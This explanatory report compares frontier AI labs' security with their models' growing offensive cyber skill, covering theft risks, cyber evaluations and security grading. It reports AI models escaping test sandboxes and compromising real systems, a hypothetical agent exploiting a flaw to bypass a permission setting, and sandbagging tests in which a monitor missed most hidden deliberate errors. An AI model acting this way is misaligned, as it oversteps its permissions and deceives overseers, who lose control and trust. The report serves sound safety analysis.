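# Measuring whether AI labs' security keeps pace with their models' offensive cyber skill

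## Why a lab's security and its models' hacking skill are compared

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at the limit of what current methods can do. Like banks and drug companies, they run large computer networks and have to keep intruders out, but the labs' main products can also break into networks.

Offensive cyber skill is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems and to complete an intrusion. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, a device or its settings that lets someone do what the owner meant to prevent. An exploit is the code or series of actions that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, read and write files and take many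 steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) said that frontier agents could now perform complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, including finding new vulnerabilities. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are six large AI developers. He described this ability as the continuation of a trend rather than a sudden jump. In 2025, for example, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used then-leading models to find 15 zero-days in open-source software, and a Google agent found roughly 20 more that summer.

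Whether a lab's security is good enough depends on what it protects and who might attack it. As AI models get better at hacking, both change, because the models become more valuable to steal and attackers can use them to break in. This is why a lab's security is compared with its models' hacking skill instead of being judged alone.

### What a lab has to protect

The most familiar asset is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without the lab's help or supervision. Anthropic's publicly released models, for example, come with filters that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, but someone running a stolen copy has no reason to run the filters too.

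Besides the weights, a lab has its training code, the software that turns data and computing power into a model, and the knowledge of why that code is written as it is. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. As a measure of its value, they report that better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

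Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen insight can't be run, but a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can apply it to every later model they build. A lab can keep weights on a few central servers, whereas a training method may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of a team of researchers. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to pass on in a phone call. The twenty experts RAND consulted thought that human channels, such as recruited or careless staff, were highly feasible for attackers of every class, including amateurs.

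A lab also needs to protect the environments where it tests what its models can do. For cyber tests, it often removes a model's refusals and filters to see its full skill, so the model is most dangerous there. Outside testers run some of these environments on their own machines, so the lab does not own them all.

The lab's internal AI agents write code, generate data and operate tools, and they need permissions to do it, much as employees do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using two models heavily for such work, Mythos 5 and a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. The strongest model on a lab's network may therefore be a model nobody outside the lab has been able to test.

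As a model gets better at hacking, it becomes more worth stealing, more useful to outsiders who attack the lab with AI, and capable of more harm from inside the lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names all three risks: the usual theft of weights and intellectual property, outsiders using AI models to attack their way in, and the company's own models "hacking out" of its systems. Anthropic wrote that these risks had become more acute with its Mythos-class models.

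### The model as a target

Suppose a lab trains a model that can find serious flaws in power companies' software within an afternoon. A foreign intelligence service had no interest in the lab's previous model because its own staff were better. It now thinks stealing a copy of the new model is worth two years of effort and the recruitment of one of the lab's employees. The lab's defences are as strong as before, but they now face an attacker they were not built to stop.

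Hackers and spies who work for a government or with its support are the hardest attackers to stop, because they have money and patience and aren't limited to attacking through computers. In spring 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. RAND's scale for protecting model weights has five security levels, and each higher level should probably stop a more capable class of attacker. Current best practice at frontier labs falls short of the top level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

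Much of the danger comes from insiders, people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors, who take or leak what they can reach, whether for money, under pressure or through carelessness. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more of them. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors might pressure staff after they join. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Constantin summarises.

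Hacking skill is only one reason to steal a model. A competitor might want the weights of a model that can't hack at all, for purely commercial reasons. But offensive skill also attracts governments and criminals who aren't competing for the lab's customers, and it increases the harm a successful theft would cause.

A model's capabilities can be copied without a break-in. In what Meserole calls adversarial distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, violating the provider's terms. The student gains the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards. Protecting the weights better does little to prevent this, because the copier has access to the outputs as a customer, so dangerous skills can spread even from a lab with a secure network.

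### AI in the hands of outside attackers

Suppose four criminals want to steal a lab's source code and demand a ransom for it. A year ago they would have given up, because none of them could understand the lab's unusual internal systems. This year they direct AI agents that can read unfamiliar code quickly and work through the night. The intrusion looks to the lab like the work of a large professional team.

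Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers of this sort, though their victims were organisations other than Anthropic. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator each ran sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic estimates that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The company wrote that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to tell who is behind it. Anthropic picked these cases as the most notable and novel, so they don't show how common such attacks are. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models,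 so the cases show what was possible with models below the top of its range.

State-backed groups also use AI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (December 2026) reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool to get into several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Beijing routinely denies such allegations.

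Attackers could use AI models to hack AI labs themselves. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that a group of security researchers called Hacktron said it had reached OpenAI's internal code repository with the help of Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and had then reported the vulnerabilities to OpenAI. A lab could need better security even if it stopped improving its own models, because the relevant skill is that of the best model an attacker can get, from any company or as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run.

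Gains in hacking skill can also help defenders, because a model that finds vulnerabilities can find them for the defender first. Companies have long employed red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does, and models now do some of that work. Anthropic has pre-release models try to break out of its own isolation software so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a lab with hundreds of security engineers and a small company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief period in which AI can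 give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage.

### The lab's own model inside the network

For the last of the three, suppose an engineer asks an internal agent to speed up a slow set of software tests overnight. A permission setting blocks the agent, so it exploits a flaw in the program that enforces the setting and finishes the job. The tests now run faster, but the agent also has access to a server that holds model weights, even though no one attacked the lab or asked the agent to bypass the setting.

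Security engineers defend against this with containment, which means keeping a model that is being trained, tested or used inside the systems where it is meant to stay. The basic tool is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A sandbox can fail in two ways. In a sandbox escape, the model exploits a flaw to reach systems that the sandbox should have blocked. In a misconfiguration, a person has mistakenly left access to those systems open, and the model uses it. An escape is evidence about both the model's skill and the lab's security, but a model may need hardly any skill to get out through a misconfiguration.

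Containment also differs from ordinary defence because an agent starts inside the lab's systems, often with valid permissions, while an outside attacker has to get in first. A lab needs containment from the start of training, long before release and before it has measured the new model's skill. Containment failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber tests and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

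OpenAI wrote the following month that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. By then it had paused part of its training for two weeks, required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives a lab in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

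### Strong in one place, weak in another

A lab can do well against one of these dangers and badly against another. Some measures address only one of them. Walled-off meeting rooms hinder a spy but not an AI agent, and even the best sandbox will not stop an engineer whom a foreign government is blackmailing. Other measures help with several dangers at once. Blocking all outgoing traffic from a computing cluster by default makes it harder for a thief to copy weights out and for an agent to reach the internet.

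Anthropic's account of its own year is a good example. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic. In July it disclosed that Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from an outside evaluator's test environment, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic said that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, but also that the spring programme had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The second statement is more credible than the first, because a company has little to gain from inventing a gap in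 its own security work.

Uneven protection can also be a deliberate choice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab might reasonably aim for the fourth of RAND's five security levels for its weights and only the second for its research insights, if it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights. A single grade between those levels would understate how well the lab protects its weights and overstate how well it protects its insights.

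OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its standards for monitoring, alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and security "must stay ahead" of the risks. Anthropic, in its assessment of the July incidents, likewise called it critical that alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance. These statements set a goal but don't show how close the labs are to meeting it, and Anthropic says it limits what it publishes about its security controls to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore have to use incomplete evidence to judge how wide the gap is between the security that models of a given skill require and the security that labs have in place, and whether that gap is growing.

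## How models' offensive cyber skill is measured

Labs publish far more about their models' hacking skill than about their own security controls. OpenAI and Anthropic include a chapter on cyber tests in the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks at release. Security companies and governments also run their own tests. Much of the public evidence on how skill has changed over time comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested frontier models since November 2023.

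Testers mainly use capture-the-flag tasks, graded suites of narrow tasks, cyber ranges, and attempts to find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. A model can score almost perfectly on one of these and fail on another, because each covers a different part of an attacker's work. Testers commonly switch off refusals and filters, so a score usually reflects more skill than an ordinary customer could get from the model.

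### Capture-the-flag tasks and graded suites

In a capture-the-flag task, a tester hides a short piece of text, the "flag", inside a deliberately vulnerable program. A model is meant to reach the flag only by exploiting the weakness, so software can mark the attempt right or wrong without a human judge. The tasks are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare across models. But they are much simpler than a real intrusion, because the program is known to contain a weakness, the model attacks one program instead of a network, and the task ends once it has the flag.

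Capture-the-flag tests quickly became too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company had retired its capture-the-flag set by September 2026 because the test had become saturated. Scores on a saturated test are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one.

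Graded suites also compare models with people. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its narrow tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines a technical non-expert as someone, such as a data analyst, with technical training but little knowledge of security. An apprentice has worked in security for one to three years, a practitioner for three to ten, and an expert for at least ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

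The best models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert task. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

However, the expert score is based on only eight of the 70 tasks that the AI Security Institute uses for comparisons over time, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Solving one more of the eight can raise the score by 12.5 percentage points. Even a perfect score would show only that a model has an expert's separate skills, not that it can combine them over a day's work.

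### From task lengths to a time horizon

Four levels make a coarse scale. A cyber time horizon replaces them with a single continuous measure, the time that a human expert needs for a task. The method comes from METR, a non-profit research group that applies it to software engineering. AISI's version, which the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes, has five steps:

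1. AISI gives each task in its narrow suite a length in human time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.
2. It runs a model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how much the model can think and try.
3. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer. From that pattern AISI estimates the length at which the model still succeeds 80% of the time, and this length is the model's horizon.
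4. It recalculates the horizon on 1,000 random resamples of the tasks and runs, which shows how far the result depends on luck and on the choice of tasks.
5. It takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. The doubling time is the number of months in which the curve doubles.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In AISI's setup, it would succeed four times out of five on tasks like those in the suite that take an expert 16 minutes. The figure isn't a limit on how long the model can work. The model can also succeed at some longer tasks and fail at some shorter ones, because the tasks that are hard for models aren't always the ones that are hard for people.

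A horizon of *H* that doubles every *d* months becomes *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to 94 minutes at the faster one. Over two years, it would grow by a factor of 8 at the slower rate and about 34 at the faster one.

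Some of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 comes from leaving out the slower early years, so it doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. The 8-month figure in the *Trends Report* draws on models going back to early 2023 and on expert estimates of task length. The later figure starts in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

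The 4.7-month estimate is fairly stable within the period it covers. AISI found that leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over the same period. This similar result makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to AISI's tasks, although both organisations use the same basic method, so any flaw in it would affect both estimates.

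Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends. AISI couldn't say exactly how far above, because the suite had too few hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time after AISI lifted the token limit. A model's horizon is the task length beyond which it fails too often, so the horizon can't be measured if the model doesn't fail. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

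### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to complete a long chain of attack steps. Unlike a short puzzle, it requires the model to keep track of the information it has found, choose where to go next and recover from dead ends. Testers can count the steps completed, so a model that doesn't finish still gets partial credit.

In late 2025 models still did badly at this. One AISI range had nine flags in sequence. Of the first three, models could increasingly capture the easiest but rarely the other two, even when AISI tested each flag separately.

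"The Last Ones", the range that AISI has reported on most, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 also completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so models from two companies had achieved similar results within a short time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one model family.

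AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%, and with 6 in 10 it runs from about 31% to 83%. The newer checkpoint was probably better at The Last Ones, but the two intervals overlap heavily. The first completion of Cooling Tower is firmer evidence, since a single success shows that a model can do the task.

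Both ranges had a weakness as tests: their designers had planted a chain of vulnerabilities, so a way through certainly existed. AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

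Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least about three-quarters under the test conditions. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The conditions favored the model in some respects: OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, in April the best model got through a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and by December two models were reliably getting through a better protected one.

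### Real software

Simulations contain only the weaknesses that somebody built into them, on purpose or by accident. To find out whether a model can break software that people use, testers can give it a known vulnerability and see whether it can write a working exploit, or give it a product and see whether it finds a new vulnerability.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known past flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the fix. Software then checks its progress through 16 milestones, up to complete control of what the program runs. ExploitBench is public, so different organisations can use it. British and American government institutes ran it on the Chinese model Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

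GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated by contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new version of the test, built from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it found and used two zero-days. Contamination may have inflated the perfect score, but it can't explain Astra's success with the newer vulnerabilities.

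Other benchmarks deal with contamination and cheating in different ways. SRE-Bench measures reverse engineering on 262 program files made from 19 privately developed programs, which can't have been in a model's training data. ExploitGym has 869 known vulnerabilities, gives no credit for partial progress, and uses a second AI model to check that the exploit used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

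Tests that ask a model to find new vulnerabilities come closest to what a skilled attacker does. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, runs one called FrontierCyber. The model gets a piece of current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, such as changing data it shouldn't be able to change. Nobody has planted a weakness in the product, and there may be no way to reach the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device.

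OpenAI also ran its own long searches, in which its experts supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra had source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. In 29 hours it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. The experts then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of the public release's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. On an operating system with extra protections switched on, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

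OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability based on these tests. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with that verdict. The company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its "Elite" group. Astra's browser exploit worked with one of the browser's main protections disabled. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the targets and working conditions differed. But OpenAI describes only two hardened targets in detail, and its first condition requires "many". There is good evidence that Astra can break some hardened software.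 It is less clear how much it can break, and outsiders can't check because OpenAI is withholding the products' names until their makers have had time to fix them.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests models against 22 targets inspired by software in the company's internal systems, including programs that control what an isolated model can send out. Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. OpenAI says that further layers of isolation surround these programs, so the score measures how often a model gets through the first layer.

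Vulnerability searches have drawbacks as measurements. Nobody knows how many flaws a product contains, so a model that finds none may have missed several or may have had nothing to find. The difficulty also changes as makers repair their products, which is why Irregular compared the two models on the same snapshot of the benchmark. Defenders run such searches too. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems.

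### The newest models

The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that both models took.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (SRE-Bench, best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% | OpenAI |
| Software like OpenAI's own (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | OpenAI |
| Real products, easy (FrontierCyber) | 14% | 63% | Irregular |
| Real products, medium (FrontierCyber) | 15% | 30% | Irregular |
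| Real products, hard (FrontierCyber) | 17% | 39% | Irregular |
| Long multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% | Irregular |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | Irregular |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% | Irregular |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | Irregular |
| Zero Energy range | no run solved | every completed run solved | AISI |

The short tasks had little room left for improvement, so judged on those alone, Astra would look like a modest step forward from Sol. Its larger gains were on real products and long attacks. Astra did no better than Sol at avoiding detection, although both models had plenty of room to improve there.

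Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The Mythos results are the relevant ones for judging the harm from a theft, since a thief can remove the filters. In its September 2026 system card for version 5.1 of the pair, Anthropic described them as the strongest cyber models it had released and reported that they matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests.

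Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and models don't always improve at both. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that XBOW, a company that builds AI for security testing, found Mythos Preview excellent at spotting flaws but less effective at exploiting them. A score for only one of these skills can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

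Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 account of Mythos and classified systems is weaker evidence than any of these scores because it is second-hand. A test result comes with a defined task, a number of attempts and a list of which safeguards were on. Without those details, nobody can judge how hard the task was or how much help the model had.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of the current Gemini 4 models, reached the cyber "alert threshold" in the company's safety framework but not its Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The alert threshold is an early warning that a model may be getting close to the Critical Capability Level. Google and OpenAI both use the word "critical", but each company wrote its own definition, so their assessments can't be used to rank the models. A shared test would allow a ranking, but AISI's Zero Energy results cover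 only OpenAI models so far. The institute expects to test other labs' models in future.

### How far open-weight models trail

Attackers without access to the best closed models can use open-weight ones. AISI measures how far each open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the earlier closed model it matches and counting the months between their releases.

AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for the leading open-weight models of mid-2026, against 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The strongest was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On narrow tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had a lag of five months on narrow tasks, but on the range it fell below Claude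 Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release. The 4-to-7-month figure describes the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind on long attacks. AISI gives its range comparison less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months makes it about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model's. This estimate assumes steady growth, but the frontier jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether or when open-weight models will repeat the jump.

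Lower prices narrow the practical gap between cheaper models and frontier ones. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that cheaper models can now overtake a frontier model if users give them more time. He said this didn't work half a year earlier, because a cheap model would get lost on a long task however many chances it had.

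### Why a score can be too low

AISI acknowledges that its horizon figures understate what models can do, because its limit of 2.5 million tokens is low. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million, and it found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Newer models gain the most from a larger budget, so a fixed limit lowers their results more than those of older models, and the measured trend may be slower than the real one. AISI keeps the limit because without it the newest models succeed so often that a horizon can't be calculated.

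A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model instructions and tools and feeds it the results of each action. In 2025 AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. Outside testers seldom have time to do this for every model, and they often can't retrain a model for the task, which a thief with the weights could do. Their scores may therefore understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its own scores as a lower bound too.

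Sensible safety precautions may also lower test scores, because they can stop models from looking things up online as real attackers can. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real systems during one of its evaluations. It resumed most of its testing with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI now keeps its ExploitGym runs offline throughout.

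A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

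In all of these cases, the model was told to underperform. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests for models that planned to underperform without being told to, and found none. Those models came before Astra, though, and the search relied on what they wrote in their reasoning, which Astra is better at controlling. There is no sign that sandbagging has lowered any published cyber score, but that is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

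### Why a score can be too high

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin after the attacker has got into the network, which can be a hard step in a real attack. No one monitored the network, no defensive software ran on the machines, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. On a range of this kind, a model that makes hundreds of noisy attempts gets the same score as one that works quietly, although in a company with a competent security team, one alarm can be enough to end an intrusion.

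This matters more because Irregular's tasks on avoiding detection are the ones where Astra did not improve on its predecessor. Those tasks are part of a set of only 22 short challenges, so the result is only suggestive. But if it holds more widely, the range results overstate how much more dangerous the newest models are to a well-defended network, because ranges measure the skills that improved but not the ability to avoid detection.

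Help from the testers can raise scores too. ExploitBench supplies the source code and the fix, and OpenAI supplied source code in its long searches. An attacker may not have the source code for a commercial product. XBOW's results suggest that this advantage matters less than it did. In its tests on web applications, GPT-5 relied heavily on source code and missed 40% of vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 without the code did better than GPT-5 with it. Interacting with the running website, as any outside attacker can, helped most.

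These errors don't cancel out, because they apply to different situations. When an attacker can study software on their own machine, no defenders are involved, so published scores are more likely to be too low than too high. A high range score is much weaker evidence that a model could break into a live network with people guarding it, such as a frontier lab's. Zero Energy's stronger controls made it more like such a network, but it still had no one defending it. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges to make them more realistic. Without waiting for those results, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the Zero Energy findings, that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks they face.

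## How a lab's security is graded

Security grades depend more on inspection and expert judgement than scores for hacking skill do. Testers can run a model through the same task a hundred times and count its successes, but they can't have a foreign intelligence service attack a lab repeatedly to see how often it gets in. Security grades also measure different things, which people often confuse.

A lab's security can be graded on compliance, maturity or resistance. Compliance means having the controls on a list, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. An auditor can check that the lab has a written procedure for this and followed it in a sample of cases. Security maturity is how complete, consistent and well tested the lab's practices are. A reviewer can look at whether every team closes accounts promptly, month after month, and whether anyone would notice if one team stopped. Resistance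 is the ability to stop a given attacker. Someone worried about theft will want to know whether a criminal group with a former employee's password could still reach the model weights.

A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another. A large company may close every account the day an employee leaves and still lose its weights to a spy agency that gets in without a password. A ten-person lab may have no written procedures and fail any audit, but keep its weights on a machine with no network connection, in a room that only two people can enter.

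### Certificates and maturity tiers

Companies usually use an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report to show compliance. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company chooses which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks to them and selects controls. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company has to justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor then checks that the company's practice matches its documents.

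For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant compares a company's controls with criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, so it provides some evidence of maturity.

These documents help a customer check that a supplier takes basic care with security, but they are weaker evidence that a lab can keep its weights from being stolen. The company sets the scope, so a lab could certify its chat product and leave out the cluster where it trains new models. Neither document is tied to a particular class of attacker, so an auditor can confirm that a lab logs access to its weights without assessing whether the logs would reveal a state-backed intruder.

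Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024), has four tiers for the maturity of an organisation's security: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. In a lab at the Partial tier, staff deal with security problems as they come up. At Risk Informed, managers have approved a way of working, but some teams may not follow it. At Repeatable, the whole organisation follows formal policies and updates them regularly. At Adaptive, it also changes its practices as threats change and as it learns from incidents. NIST applies the tiers both to how leaders govern security and to the daily work of managing risk, from protecting systems to recovering from attacks.

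NIST doesn't prescribe how an organisation should achieve the framework's outcomes, so a hospital and a chip maker can both use it. But *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that organisations with no shared way of judging threats can come to very different views of what good security requires. That may be reasonable for a company that risks only its own money, but it is a problem when a theft could harm the public. A lab might reach the Adaptive tier by becoming excellent at stopping criminals without planning for an attack by a state.

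### Five classes of attacker

RAND's framework first sorts hostile operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, then matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The table gives the approximate upper limit of each class, using definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later reused unchanged.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Examples | Matching level |
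|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; hacker groups on low-priority targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
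| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year, with a state's resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
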